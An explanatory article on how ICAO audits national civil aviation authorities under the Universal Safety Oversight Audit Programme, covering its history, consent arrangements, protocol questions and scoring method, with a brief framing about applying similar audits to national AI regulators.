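# ICAO's audits of national aviation regulators, and whether states' oversight of AI could be checked the same way

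## Who is responsible for aviation safety, and what ICAO audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation and has 193 member states. Its oldest job is to write technical standards for international flying, which governments then put into their own national rules. Since 1999 it has also checked whether those governments can enforce the rules, through the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 states, according to ICAO's 2025 *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The programme has used this continuous monitoring approach since 2013, with ongoing reporting and targeted visits instead of one audit per cycle.

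An audit gives the state a percentage score (the worldwide average was about 69 at the end of 2024) and a list of deficiencies, called findings, that it must correct. If ICAO discovers that a state is letting someone operate below the minimum requirements, and that this creates an immediate danger, it also issues a significant safety concern. People who work on AI governance look at the programme because it checks governments. Countries have begun to write rules for AI developers, but each has trouble telling whether another country enforces its rules. Under some proposals, an international body would audit AI regulators much as ICAO audits aviation regulators.

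### The airline, the authority and ICAO

Suppose a Colombian airline flies passengers from Bogotá over Peru to Santiago, Chile. The airline, called the operator in aviation law, is primarily responsible for the flight's safety. It trains the crew, maintains the aircraft, decides how much fuel to load, and can cancel the flight if something looks wrong.

The airline cannot fly without documents from a state. The state's civil aviation authority issues these documents and inspects the people who hold them. Colombia's authority is Aeronáutica Civil, or Aerocivil. It has granted the airline an air operator certificate, which permits it to fly passengers commercially. It has also licensed the pilots and, if the aircraft is on the Colombian register, certified it as airworthy.

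Many airlines lease aircraft registered in another country, so two states share oversight of them. Article 83 bis of the aviation treaty lets the state of registry transfer some of its duties to the state of the operator. ICAO reports that most states that have ratified the article have gaps in the national laws needed for such a transfer, so it can be unclear which state should oversee the aircraft.

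Most of the authority's work is checking, year after year, whether an airline still deserves the certificate it was granted. Inspectors visit the airline's bases, ride along in the cockpit and read maintenance records. When they find something wrong, they need the legal power to demand a correction, and to fine, restrict or suspend an airline that does not make one. All of this is called safety oversight, which is what a state does to make sure that those it licenses or certifies meet safety rules. ICAO defines oversight as "the active control of the aviation industry and service providers" by the competent authorities. Because that control must be active, a country with a full set of regulations but only two inspectors has very little oversight.

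A state may delegate parts of the work to a regional organisation, another state or an industry body. ICAO's position is that the state remains responsible for whatever it delegates, and that it still needs enough staff of its own to deal with the delegate and understand what the delegate reports.

ICAO operates at a third level and licenses nobody. Neither the Colombian airline nor its pilots hold an ICAO certificate, and ICAO has no inspectors who could keep the aircraft at the gate. On its website, ICAO describes the interpretation and implementation of its standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities", and it refers questions about a country's compliance to that country's civil aviation authority. Impactpool's *ICAO*, a profile of the organisation on a recruitment site, explains that states always enforce their national regulations and that ICAO standards never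 override them.

ICAO also has little power to punish anyone. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two measures that states can take against one another through the organisation. The Assembly, in which all members sit, can suspend the voting power of a state that defaults on its responsibilities. States also undertake to close their airspace to an airline if the ICAO Council, the governing body of 36 states, decides that the airline is defying a final ruling. Both measures are part of the procedure for settling disputes between states, and neither can be used to ground an airline for poor maintenance. Somebody has to persuade Aerocivil or a country on the route to do that.

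### What states agreed to in Chicago

The division of labour goes back to the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention), which states signed at Chicago on 7 December 1944. Article 1 recognises that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and under Article 6 a scheduled international service needs the permission of each state it flies over or into. Peru and Chile could therefore turn the Bogotá flight away or, in principle, insist on doing their own checks of the aircraft and pilots before letting them in.

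If every state did that, international flying would be nearly unworkable. An airline flying to forty countries would face forty inspections of the same aircraft, each against a different rulebook. The Convention avoids this mainly through two articles, under which states adopt common rules and in return accept each other's paperwork.

Under Article 37 of the Convention, each state undertakes to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its aviation regulations, and ICAO adopts international standards and recommended practices for this purpose. A standard is a specification that ICAO considers necessary for the safety or regularity of international flying, and states commit to conform to it. States commit only to try to conform to recommended practices, which ICAO considers desirable but not necessary. ICAO publishes both in the Annexes to the Convention. There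 are now 19 Annexes, each on a subject such as personnel licensing or the operation of aircraft.

ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* describes a body of nineteen qualified specialists that considers and recommends each proposed standard or recommended practice before the Council adopts it. The process typically takes about two years. ICAO counts more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in force across the Annexes and six further sets of procedures. Auditors can use these detailed, agreed provisions as criteria.

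The Annexes do not bind states in the way the Convention does, and Article 37 commits states only to "collaborate", which is weaker than "comply". Article 38 requires a state to notify ICAO if its rules or practices differ from a standard. ICAO found that just over 60 per cent of the states it had audited had an effective system for doing so.

Under Article 33, countries do not have to recertify every foreign aircraft and pilot that flies in, as the aviation training firm Sassofia explains in *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention*. Chile must recognise Colombian certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences as valid, but only if Colombia issued them under requirements "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. Article 33 covers aircraft and crew but not the airline's operator certificate. Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft, requires states to recognise that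 certificate on the same kind of condition.

Read literally, the condition concerns Colombia's written rules, which Chilean officials can read. They cannot easily see whether a Colombian inspector applied those rules to this aircraft and this captain. Chilean inspectors may board the aircraft on the ground at Santiago, look at its documents and notice a worn tyre. But they will not learn whether the examiner who passed the first officer was competent, or whether anyone has visited the airline's maintenance hangar in the past two years.

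If an aircraft or a licence holder falls short of an international standard, Articles 39 and 40 of the Convention require the certificate or licence to carry a note of the shortfall, and the aircraft or person then needs permission from each country they enter. But the issuing authority can note only the shortfalls it knows about, and it will not know about them if it does not inspect.

So weak oversight in one country can endanger people wherever its aircraft fly. If Aerocivil missed a failing maintenance programme, the people at risk would include passengers who bought their tickets in Santiago and villagers under the flight path in Peru, none of whom has any say over Aerocivil's budget. Governments also have a poor incentive to fund oversight, because a government that spends less on inspectors keeps the whole saving but shares the risk with every country its airlines serve.

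Weak oversight is also common, at least by ICAO's count. The figures that ICAO gives for the end of 2024 bear directly on the certificates that Article 33 obliges other states to accept:

- Only half of member states have an effective process for approving the training programmes that lead to a first licence, and the majority have no effective system for supervising the examiners who conduct flight and practical tests.
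- Nearly half of audited states have not implemented formal programmes to check that airlines, maintenance organisations or both continue to comply with airworthiness rules.
- 46 per cent have no documented process for stepping in when an airline's reliability data point to a degraded level of safety.
- About 40 per cent have not implemented procedures for graduated penalties, such as fines or suspensions, against airlines that leave known deficiencies uncorrected.

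ICAO says the main obstacle to effective oversight is a shortage of staff. 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, who can often earn more in the industry they would be inspecting.

These percentages count every state equally, whether it has a handful of aircraft or as many as the United States, so the share of the world's flights under weak oversight is presumably much smaller. ICAO also marks a requirement as unmet when a state has done only part of the work, so "not implemented" can mean an incomplete programme or none at all. Even so, a country that accepts foreign certificates on trust is taking a real risk with some of them.

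### Auditing a regulator and auditing an airline

The airline industry inspects airlines itself. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, created the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. It assesses an airline's operational management and control systems against a single set of standards, which IATA developed with several national authorities, including the US Federal Aviation Administration. IATA-accredited organisations carry out the audits, and an airline that passes is listed on a public registry for two years. The registry has included about 400 airlines. More recently, IATA has been moving from a uniform audit to one whose scope depends on the airline's risks and audit history.

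ICAO audits states. Its audit of Colombia, from 30 March to 4 May 2022, examined the country's aviation law, its aviation authority, its inspectors and what they did about the problems they found.

If some of the Bogotá airline's captains had missed their recurrent simulator training, an IOSA auditor could find this in the airline's training records, and the airline would have to correct it. An ICAO auditor, who might never learn about these captains, would check whether Aerocivil has a surveillance programme that would detect the missed sessions, whether its inspectors are trained to recognise the problem, and whether its file on the last such case shows that someone followed it up.

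The two audits therefore support different conclusions. A place on the IOSA registry is evidence about one airline at the time of its audit. A good ICAO result is evidence that the state has the means to hold all its airlines to the standard, including future ones, but it does not certify any of them as safe. A bad result does not show that a particular airline is unsafe, because an airline can do well under a weak authority when its owners, insurers and foreign partners demand it.

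Auditing regulators is more practical than auditing the whole industry because there are far fewer of them. ICAO has 193 member states, and it completed almost 100 audits, follow-up visits and other activities from 2022 to 2024. At that rate it could not cover every airline, repair shop, flying school, airport and control tower in the world, and trying to do so would duplicate work that the Convention gives to states. However, auditing regulators gives ICAO only indirect evidence about safety. It has to assume that an authority with adequate laws, staff and procedures will actually catch an airline that skimps on safety.

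The auditors' access also differs. IATA requires its members to have IOSA registration, so an airline that wants to join must admit the auditors. ICAO's members are sovereign states, and nothing in Articles 33, 37 or 38 gives its auditors a right to enter Aerocivil's offices and request the inspection files.

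## Obtaining the right to audit a state

ICAO needed governments' agreement to inspect them. By the time it began seeking that agreement in 1995, the United States was already assessing foreign aviation authorities independently.

### The United States assesses foreign regulators

On 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52, a Colombian airliner, ran out of fuel on its way into New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The crash raised questions about how the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), oversaw foreign airlines flying to the US. That December, the newspaper *Newsday* ran a five-part series on the poor safety records of some of these airlines. At a congressional hearing in June 1991, the FAA announced that it would examine whether foreign authorities were meeting their oversight responsibilities, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 1992).

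The FAA first ran a trial, visiting twelve countries whose airlines wanted to fly to or from the United States. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program* explains that the results convinced the agency it needed a permanent programme. It formally established IASA on 24 August 1992.

IASA works through the permit that a foreign airline needs from the US Department of Transportation. Before issuing one, the department asks the FAA to evaluate the aviation authority in the airline's home country. The FAA normally sends assessors, who judge the authority, not the airline, by ICAO's standards. The United States therefore did not need a treaty right to audit other countries' authorities. A government could turn the assessors away, but its airlines would then struggle to get a permit.

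The FAA decided in 1994 to publish its conclusions, as it announced in *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments*. It began with three ratings and now uses two, which *IASA Results Definitions* explains. Category 1 means the authority licenses and oversees airlines in accordance with ICAO standards. Category 2 means it does not, and a single deficiency, such as a missing law or regulation, is enough for that rating.

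Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, but they cannot add new ones. They also cannot codeshare with US airlines (sell seats on a flight under the US airline's flight number), and they may face more inspections on the ground. The restrictions apply even to an airline with an excellent record, because the FAA is rating its regulator. Such an airline has a strong reason to lobby its government for more inspectors.

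But IASA leaves large gaps. It covers only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, carry a US airline's code or want to do either. An airline that flies only between two African countries is outside its scope. The FAA's list of April 2025, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, has just over 80 entries, four of them in Category 2, while ICAO has 193 members. Nobody assesses the United States under the programme, and the FAA can change the terms by publishing a policy statement. If every large market ran a programme like this, authorities would face the kind of duplicate inspections that the Chicago Convention spared airlines.

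### From voluntary assessments to continuous monitoring

Delegates to ICAO's 1992 Assembly also raised concerns that some states seemed unable to carry out their oversight functions, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) recounts that the ICAO Council approved a voluntary assessment programme on 7 June 1995 and that assessments began in March 1996. ICAO assessed only the states that asked, and gave each full report only to the state assessed.

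By October 1998, 85 of ICAO's 185 members had requested an assessment and ICAO had completed 70, Graham Warwick reported in the magazine *Flight International*. The assessors had found many deficiencies in the states they visited. About 100 other states had not applied, and ICAO had no comparable information on them. A government that knew its aviation authority was failing had little reason to request an assessment, though some of these states may have had excellent oversight and seen no need for one.

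In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montréal to discuss a global strategy for safety oversight. ICAO's Council told the Secretary General to develop a plan to address the meeting's recommendations. It reviewed the plan in May 1998 and decided to recommend a universal audit programme to the Assembly. At its September–October 1998 session, the Assembly adopted Resolution A32-11 by consensus, without a vote. The resolution established USOAP, under which ICAO was to carry out "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits of every member state, starting in January 1999. Warwick put the cost of the first three years at $5 million, or about $27,000 per state.

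The first audits covered only three subjects: personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. A state could do well on all three without any auditor having looked at how it supervised its control towers and airports or investigated accidents. In 2001 the Assembly decided to add these subjects. The Council planned the expansion for 2004 but then postponed it. ICAO told the 2004 Assembly that a single comprehensive audit would be more effective and economical. The Assembly agreed, and from 2005 the audits covered the safety provisions of all the safety-related Annexes. ICAO was to audit each state at least once every six years.

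This closed the gaps in subject matter, but it left long intervals between audits. An authority could lose half its inspectors a year after the auditors left, and its published result might not change for years. The fixed cycle also sent auditors to states where nothing had changed. In 2007 the Assembly asked the Council to study alternatives, and the Council wanted a programme that took account of risk and used ICAO's resources better. A study group set up in 2008 compared six options and recommended continuous monitoring, partly because of its cost. ICAO launched it in January 2013 after a two-year transition. States now report changes through an online platform, and ICAO uses this and other information to decide where to send a team and what the team should examine.

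Under its new approach, continuous monitoring, ICAO chooses its visits by risk and available resources, so a state that seems to present little risk can wait a long time. By the end of 2024, ICAO had carried out at least one activity under this approach in 159 states, but at least 28 states that it had audited under the earlier arrangements were still waiting for one.

### The memorandum of understanding

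"Mandatory" is a slightly misleading word for these audits. In 1998 the Assembly also urged each state to sign a memorandum of understanding, under which ICAO audits on its own initiative but "always with the consent of the State to be audited". The resolution committed ICAO to auditing every state, but ICAO still needed a state's signature to get access to its authority's offices and files. ICAO says it cannot conduct an activity in a state that has not returned a signed copy.

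The 2011 manual contains a model memorandum. Its main terms are as follows:

| | The state's promises | ICAO's promises |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | To accept scheduled visits, unless both sides agree on other dates for good reason | To give at least 120 days' notice and name the team at least 45 days ahead |
| Information and access | To appoint a coordinator, keep its online information current, and open its files, staff and facilities to the team | To send a plan of the visit in advance and work in English, French or Spanish |
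| Costs | To pay for interpreters, office space and any travel between sites inside the country | To pay for the team's travel to and from the country and its daily allowance |
| Results | To comment on the draft report within 45 days, and propose corrective action within 45 days of receiving the findings | To hand over draft findings before leaving, a draft report within 90 days and a final report within 165 |

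These terms let the auditors interview inspectors, read licensing files and enter restricted areas at airports and air traffic facilities. The state also agrees that team members are immune from legal process for anything they say, write or do in their official capacity, which protects an auditor who writes that a powerful official's department has failed.

In the last 90 days before an audit, the state can change the date only for a compelling reason, which it must put to the president of the ICAO Council. If the state and ICAO disagree about what the memorandum means, they negotiate. The model text does not provide for a court or arbitrator.

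A state can also refuse to sign and take part. ICAO then reports the refusal to the Council and informs all other member states. The manual mentions no fine or loss of rights. Any further consequences would have to come from the other states, which then know that ICAO could not check the authority that issues the certificates they accept.

### Coverage and postponements

Outright refusal seems to have been rare. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members. The other six were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. Three are small island states and three have suffered long armed conflicts, so small aviation sectors and poor security probably explain why they had not been audited better than objections to the audit do.

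The 187 include Afghanistan and Iraq, where ICAO examined documents without visiting. It does this when security conditions rule out a visit or a state has very little aviation. Such an audit does not produce a score by itself, so the coverage figure slightly overstates how many authorities ICAO has examined in full.

Delay is a more common way to avoid an audit, at least temporarily. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO completed almost 100 activities and postponed ten at states' request. ICAO describes the postponements as a significant increase. Some states may have had good reasons, but a late postponement leaves ICAO with a team without an assignment, and trainee auditors lose practice they need to qualify.

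ICAO has responded by discouraging postponement. It now lists postponed visits, with the reasons, in an activity plan that all member states can read. It asks states to request a postponement at least 120 days before the visit, and if they ask later, it invites them to reimburse any costs it cannot recover. An advisory group also recommended escalating measures against states that postpone. ICAO would first send a mandatory information request and could then, if appropriate, issue a significant safety concern. ICAO added provisions on this to the 2023 edition of its manual. Such a concern would be a much heavier penalty than the one the 2011 manual sets for refusing to sign, which is only to tell other governments.

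### Who supplies and pays for the auditors

ICAO does not have enough staff to do all the audits, so it asks states to nominate specialists, trains them, and borrows them for individual visits. At the end of 2024 it had 114 auditors on its roster, of whom only 14 were qualified to audit accident investigation and about three in ten were 60 or older. Eight countries, including the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, had also lent experts for longer periods, as had the European Union's aviation safety agency.

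Borrowing auditors gives ICAO people with recent experience of running an aviation authority, which permanent staff in Montréal would find hard to maintain. But many of its auditors come from the authorities it audits. An official might go easy on a neighbouring country if he expects its inspectors to visit his own authority next year. ICAO requires team members to be independent of whatever they audit and free of conflicts of interest. They must also hand over their notes at the end of a visit, and borrowed auditors must delete their electronic files. These rules deal with confidentiality and obvious conflicts, but they cannot entirely remove the awkwardness of judging colleagues.

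The arrangement also depends on authorities being able to spare good inspectors for ICAO, but many cannot recruit enough for their own work.

The programme has had funding problems for most of its existence. In 2001 the Assembly asked the Council to move all the programme's activities into ICAO's regular budget, which member states fund through their contributions. The budget the Assembly approved in 2022 still covered only part of the programme's cost, and ICAO's Secretary General had to find additional funds.

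In *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), ICAO warned that experienced staff were retiring while a budget fixed in cash terms, with no increase for inflation, limited hiring. If it could find the money, ICAO planned to do work in 2026–2028 that would raise the programme's staff costs by 15 per cent. The draft resolution it put to the 2025 Assembly urged states and donors to make voluntary contributions.

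A state can also request an audit outside ICAO's schedule. It then chooses the scope and pays all the costs, but the auditors use the same method. Member states collectively control the budget for scheduled audits and lend many of the auditors, so they can weaken the programme without any of them refusing a visit.

### Why states agreed

The order of events suggests that American pressure mattered. The FAA announced its assessments in 1991 and in September 1994 decided to publish the results. The ICAO Council approved voluntary assessments nine months later, and the Assembly made audits mandatory in 1998. By then, a government that rejected ICAO's audits would still have had to satisfy the FAA if its airlines flew to the United States. It may well have preferred an ICAO audit, since it had a voice in ICAO and the United States would have to be audited too.

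But pressure from the US market cannot explain why almost every state accepted audits, since many ICAO members had no airline flying to the United States and little to fear from a Category 2 rating. These states still had reason to want audits, because their citizens flew on foreign airlines and few of their governments could afford to send inspectors around the world as the FAA did.

ICAO also made it easy for states to agree. It started with volunteers, then audited three subjects, and added the rest only after states had some experience of the audits. It offered help with the problems it found. Assad Kotaite, then president of the ICAO Council, told Warwick that states had the political will to follow the standards but lacked information, money or adequate laws. He said that ICAO had initiated the move to mandatory audits, and he disliked sanctions because "boycotting a country will not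 make its airspace safe". Kotaite was promoting his own organisation's programme, so his account should be treated with some caution. Still, 85 states had asked for an assessment before any resolution gave them reason to expect one, although some of them may have been preparing for the FAA.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because IASA already existed when ICAO sought this right. The FAA probably made it harder for states with valuable routes to the United States to refuse, while ICAO's gradual, cheap and reciprocal programme made it easy for the others to accept. The FAA's pressure depended on earlier collective agreement, because its assessors measured foreign authorities against ICAO standards, which those governments had already undertaken to follow. If the assessors had used American rules, a government could much more easily have dismissed a bad rating as protectionism.

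## Writing the questions and calculating the score

ICAO's auditors use the same list of questions, called protocol questions, in every state. They mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation (EI), is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory, so it depends heavily on which questions ICAO asks.

### Critical elements and audit areas

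ICAO divides a state's safety oversight system into eight critical elements. Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, on safety management, sets out what a state must do under each:

1. Primary aviation legislation: pass a law that lets the authority oversee aviation and enforce its rules, and that gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records.
2. Specific operating regulations: issue detailed national rules that conform to the Annexes.
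3. State system and functions: set up an authority with enough money and qualified staff, and give the staff guidance on conflicts of interest.
4. Qualified technical personnel: set minimum qualifications for technical staff, train them and keep records of the training.
5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information: supply inspectors with up-to-date manuals, procedures, equipment and transport, and explain the regulations to the industry.
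6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval: check that people and organisations meet the requirements before they start work.
7. Surveillance: keep inspecting them afterwards, according to a plan.
8. Resolution of safety issues: make sure that someone corrects the problems in good time, and use penalties if necessary.

Elements 1 to 5 cover what a state has set up, and elements 6 to 8 cover what it does. At Aerocivil, the Colombian authority, a manual on inspecting maintenance hangars would count under element 5, and inspectors' visits to the hangars would count under element 7.

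A government can make fairly quick progress on the first five elements. For example, it can adopt another country's regulations, and ICAO has seen results for legislation improve in states that did this. However, 35 per cent of those states have no thorough process for updating their rules when ICAO amends the Annexes. Elements 6 to 8 take longer because the government must show a record of granting licences after proper tests, carrying out inspections on schedule, and following up defects until the airline fixed them.

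ICAO also sorts the questions by subject into audit areas. Eight are long established: legislation, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services (such as air traffic control) and aerodromes (airports and other landing sites). The newest edition of the questions adds a ninth, the State Safety Programme, a government's system for identifying and reducing its main aviation risks.

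Every question belongs to one area, and each question in the eight older areas also belongs to one element. For example, a question about whether the authority has enough aerodrome inspectors falls under aerodromes and element 3. ICAO can therefore calculate a score for a single element or area. A transport minister might learn that the country's airport regulations are sound but that nobody follows up on inspections.

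### From a standard to a question

ICAO has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices but fewer than 900 protocol questions, so its auditors cannot check a state's compliance with every provision. A group of experts reviewed the programme, and its recommendations appear in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. The group explained that the audit is meant to assess whether states are capable of oversight, and that states report their compliance with individual standards in a separate checklist. A new standard therefore does not always need a new question.

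Question 1.101 shows how ICAO turns a requirement into something an auditor can check. Annex 19 requires a state's aviation law to give oversight staff access to the people and places they inspect. According to *ICAO Protocol Questions*, a presentation by Marcelo Orellana for ICAO, the corresponding question is whether the law gives inspectors unrestricted access to aircraft and aviation facilities. The auditors read the law and any regulations that supplement it, looking for eleven items, including hangars, workshops, fuel storage facilities and airlines' offices. A law that let inspectors into airports but not into the workshops where mechanics repair engines would fall short.

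Other questions leave more to the auditor's judgement. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2026), a paper for aviation officials in Asia and the Pacific, reproduces the questions on aerodromes. Under question 8.039, auditors decide whether the authority has enough staff to oversee the country's airports. They review three kinds of evidence:

- the method the authority used to work out how many people it needs;
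- a list of its experts, which should show a suitable mix of skills, such as electrical engineering, firefighting and wildlife control;
- its ability to do all its work, from revising regulations to resolving safety deficiencies.

ICAO does not prescribe a number of inspectors, because a country with one airport needs fewer than a country with fifty. But two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether six inspectors are enough for ten airports.

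Question 8.925, one of the newest, requires the state to ensure that airport operators identify hazards, assess the risks and reduce them. During a visit to an airport, auditors check that operators have a process for this and use it, but the mark goes to the state. The question belongs to element 7, surveillance.

A single element can cover both what a state has set up and what it does in practice. Element 4 includes question 8.040, on whether the state has set minimum qualifications for its aerodrome inspectors, and question 8.042, for which auditors sample recruitment files to see whether the inspectors meet them. A score for elements 1 to 5 therefore includes some evidence of practice as well as paperwork.

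A state earns a satisfactory mark only when it has put in place everything the question requires. If it does not provide enough evidence, the auditors mark the question not satisfactory and ICAO issues a finding. An authority that inspects its airports well but keeps poor records can therefore lose marks for work it has done.

The experts also disputed how far the questions should go beyond ICAO's standards. They found that some rested only on recommended practices or guidance material, neither of which is mandatory. They recommended removing these questions because they thought states would struggle to justify spending money on them. ICAO now says that it links all its questions to standards, but the link can be loose. For question 8.039, on aerodrome staffing, ICAO cites only two guidance manuals, although Annex 19 contains a general requirement for sufficient staff. Such guidance is useful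 to an auditor because "sufficient" is vague without it, but it also makes it hard for a state to tell how much of what the auditor wants is mandatory.

### Cutting the list and adding to it

The experts found that the list had grown too long and contained questions that did not belong there. Some dealt with help for victims' families, pandemics or the environmental certification of aircraft, so a state's score partly reflected things other than safety oversight. Others repeated one another. Eight questions covered handling amendments to the Annexes, eight covered notifying differences from the standards and 13 covered granting exemptions. Every question takes states time to answer, and ICAO has to process the answers from some 190 states.

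The group recommended cutting the list by 10 to 20 per cent and then capping it. The ICAO Council approved its recommendations in June 2018, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2024). ICAO deleted 178 questions and made other changes, which reduced the total from 943 in the 2017 edition to 790 in the 2020 edition, a cut of 16 per cent. It began using the shorter list on 1 January 2022.

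The 2024 edition has 851 questions. ICAO has used it for audits and other activities starting after 1 July 2025, except for the questions on safety management, which apply to those starting after 1 August 2026. These account for all the growth:

| Audit area | 2020 edition | 2024 edition | New questions on safety management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Organisation of the authority | 13 | 13 | 0 |
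| Personnel licensing and training | 93 | 100 | 11 |
| Aircraft operations | 126 | 136 | 11 |
| Airworthiness | 186 | 198 | 22 |
| Accident investigation | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Air navigation services | 122 | 128 | 11 |
| Aerodromes | 143 | 153 | 11 |
| State Safety Programme | – | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 790 | 851 | 82 |

The list would have shrunk again, to 769 questions, without the 82 new ones. Of these, 66 concern whether the state makes companies run safety management systems, under which an airline or airport looks for its own hazards and deals with them before they cause an accident. The other 16 concern the State Safety Programme.

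The new total exceeds the experts' proposed cap, but the burden on states may not have grown. ICAO previously had a separate set of 80 questions on State Safety Programmes, which it graded by maturity level. The experts wanted ICAO to keep developing that approach and to give states recommendations instead of findings. ICAO chose to mark the new questions satisfactory or not satisfactory, like all the others. This makes results easier to compare, but a state still building its programme gets no credit for partial progress on a question.

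ICAO's *Update on USOAP CMA SSP Protocol Questions* (2026) explains that a State Safety Programme gets its own score. The new questions about these programmes do not affect a state's existing score until ICAO has audited the state on them.

### The formula and the method it replaced

ICAO calculates a state's overall score as follows:

EI (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

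Suppose auditors use the 790 questions of the 2020 edition and mark 90 of them not applicable because, for instance, the country has no snow to clear from runways and no aircraft manufacturers. They mark 560 of the remaining 700 questions satisfactory, so the score is 560 ÷ 700 × 100 = 80.0%. If ICAO later issues one new finding, the number of satisfactory questions falls to 559 and the score to 79.9%.

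Each question counts for a seventh of a percentage point of this state's score, whatever its subject. Question 6.202 is about accident investigators' office equipment, and until the 2024 edition auditors had to check whether the investigators had a fax machine. A "not satisfactory" on that question lowers the score as much as one for a shortage of aerodrome inspectors.

The score can also change when nothing in the state has changed, because ICAO recalculates scores whenever it revises the questions. In the 2024 edition, ICAO combined two questions on the procedures manuals of maintenance organisations. If a state had one satisfactory and one unsatisfactory mark on a pair like this, the combined question becomes unsatisfactory. The state in the example would go from 560 out of 700 to 559 out of 699, which still rounds to 80.0%. Several such changes could shift the score by a few tenths of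 a point, so differences that small between years mean little.

ICAO's older method gave the questions different weights. It calculated a percentage for each of the eight elements and then averaged the eight percentages. An element with 20 questions therefore counted as much as one with 180. The choice of method can reverse the order of two states, as this invented example shows:

| | State A | State B |
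|---|---|---|
| Element 1, legislation | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Element 6, licensing and certification | 162 of 180 (90%) | 126 of 180 (70%) |
| The other six elements | 400 of 500 (80% in each) | 400 of 500 (80% in each) |
| Older method: average of the eight elements | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Current method: all questions together | 572 of 700 (81.7%) | 546 of 700 (78.0%) |

State A licenses people and companies carefully, but its aviation law has gaps. State B has an excellent aviation law but often licenses people and companies without proper checks. State B scored higher under the older method, because one question about the law counted as much as nine about licensing. Under the current method, State A scores higher.

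Most passengers would probably prefer State A. The current formula also gives it a higher score, but because this example has more questions about licensing, not because licensing matters more to safety. When all questions have equal weight, each question ICAO adds about a subject gives that subject more influence on the score. This is why the experts wanted to remove duplicates and balance the number of questions across areas and elements.

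The current method does have the advantage that the overall score does not depend on how ICAO classifies a question. In the 2024 edition, ICAO moved 12 questions on air navigation from element 6 to element 7. Orellana explains that ICAO does not require states to certify air navigation services, and that most states already dealt with the matters they covered through surveillance. The move can change a state's scores for the two elements but not its overall score, which it could also have changed under the older method.

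### Two scores for the most important questions

Two states can both score 80 per cent overall for very different reasons. One might have small gaps everywhere, while the other has good laws and manuals but hardly ever inspects an airline. The expert group warned that the overall score can average out even significant gaps, and it was concerned because ministers and heads of aviation authorities often look only at that number. ICAO has kept the overall score, which states know well, but on the group's advice it now shows two other scores beside it.

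The first is the implementation score, which uses the same formula but counts only the questions in elements 6 to 8. The experts considered these elements more closely related to the safety of actual flights than the first five. If elements 6, 7 and 8 in the invented example have 180, 130 and 40 questions, State A gets 298 of 350 right, or 85.1%, and State B gets 262, or 74.9%. The gap grows from less than four percentage points to more than ten.

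The second score covers only the priority questions, which include those that relate directly to significant safety concerns and others where a failure might leave a danger undetected or uncorrected. The experts wanted 20 to 25 per cent of the list to be priority questions, which would be about 160 to 200 questions in the 2020 edition. They also wanted these questions to apply to most states, cover the audit areas evenly and focus on what states do, with questions about laws and procedures only where relevant.

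ICAO gives priority to the aerodrome question on whether there are enough staff, but not to the one on whether staff have job descriptions. It does not give priority to any of the 11 new aerodrome questions on safety management.

Suppose the state with 560 satisfactory answers out of 700 has 160 applicable priority questions and satisfactory answers to 96 of them. Its priority score is 60 per cent, but its overall score is 80 per cent because 464 of its answers to the other 540 questions (86 per cent) are satisfactory. ICAO advises any state with a low priority score to deal with the deficiencies urgently, because they can indicate a higher risk of a significant safety concern.

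The priority score also helps a state with 200 findings and a dozen inspectors decide where to start. The state could raise its overall score fastest by correcting the easiest findings, such as missing job descriptions, but the priority score gives it a reason to work on the priority questions first. ICAO still relies on expert judgement to choose those questions, though, and within the priority set every question again counts equally.

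### How states score

The average score of 159 states rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024. All eight elements improved, but by very different amounts:

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
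| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

States score highest on passing aviation laws and lowest on getting known problems fixed. Their scores for setting up oversight (elements 1 to 5) rose by an average of 9.6 points, while their scores for carrying it out (elements 6 to 8) rose by 3.7. One likely reason is that a state can write a regulation or a training plan in months but needs years to build a record of inspections. Another is that ICAO can confirm many corrections to laws and procedures from documents alone, so states may get credit for these sooner.

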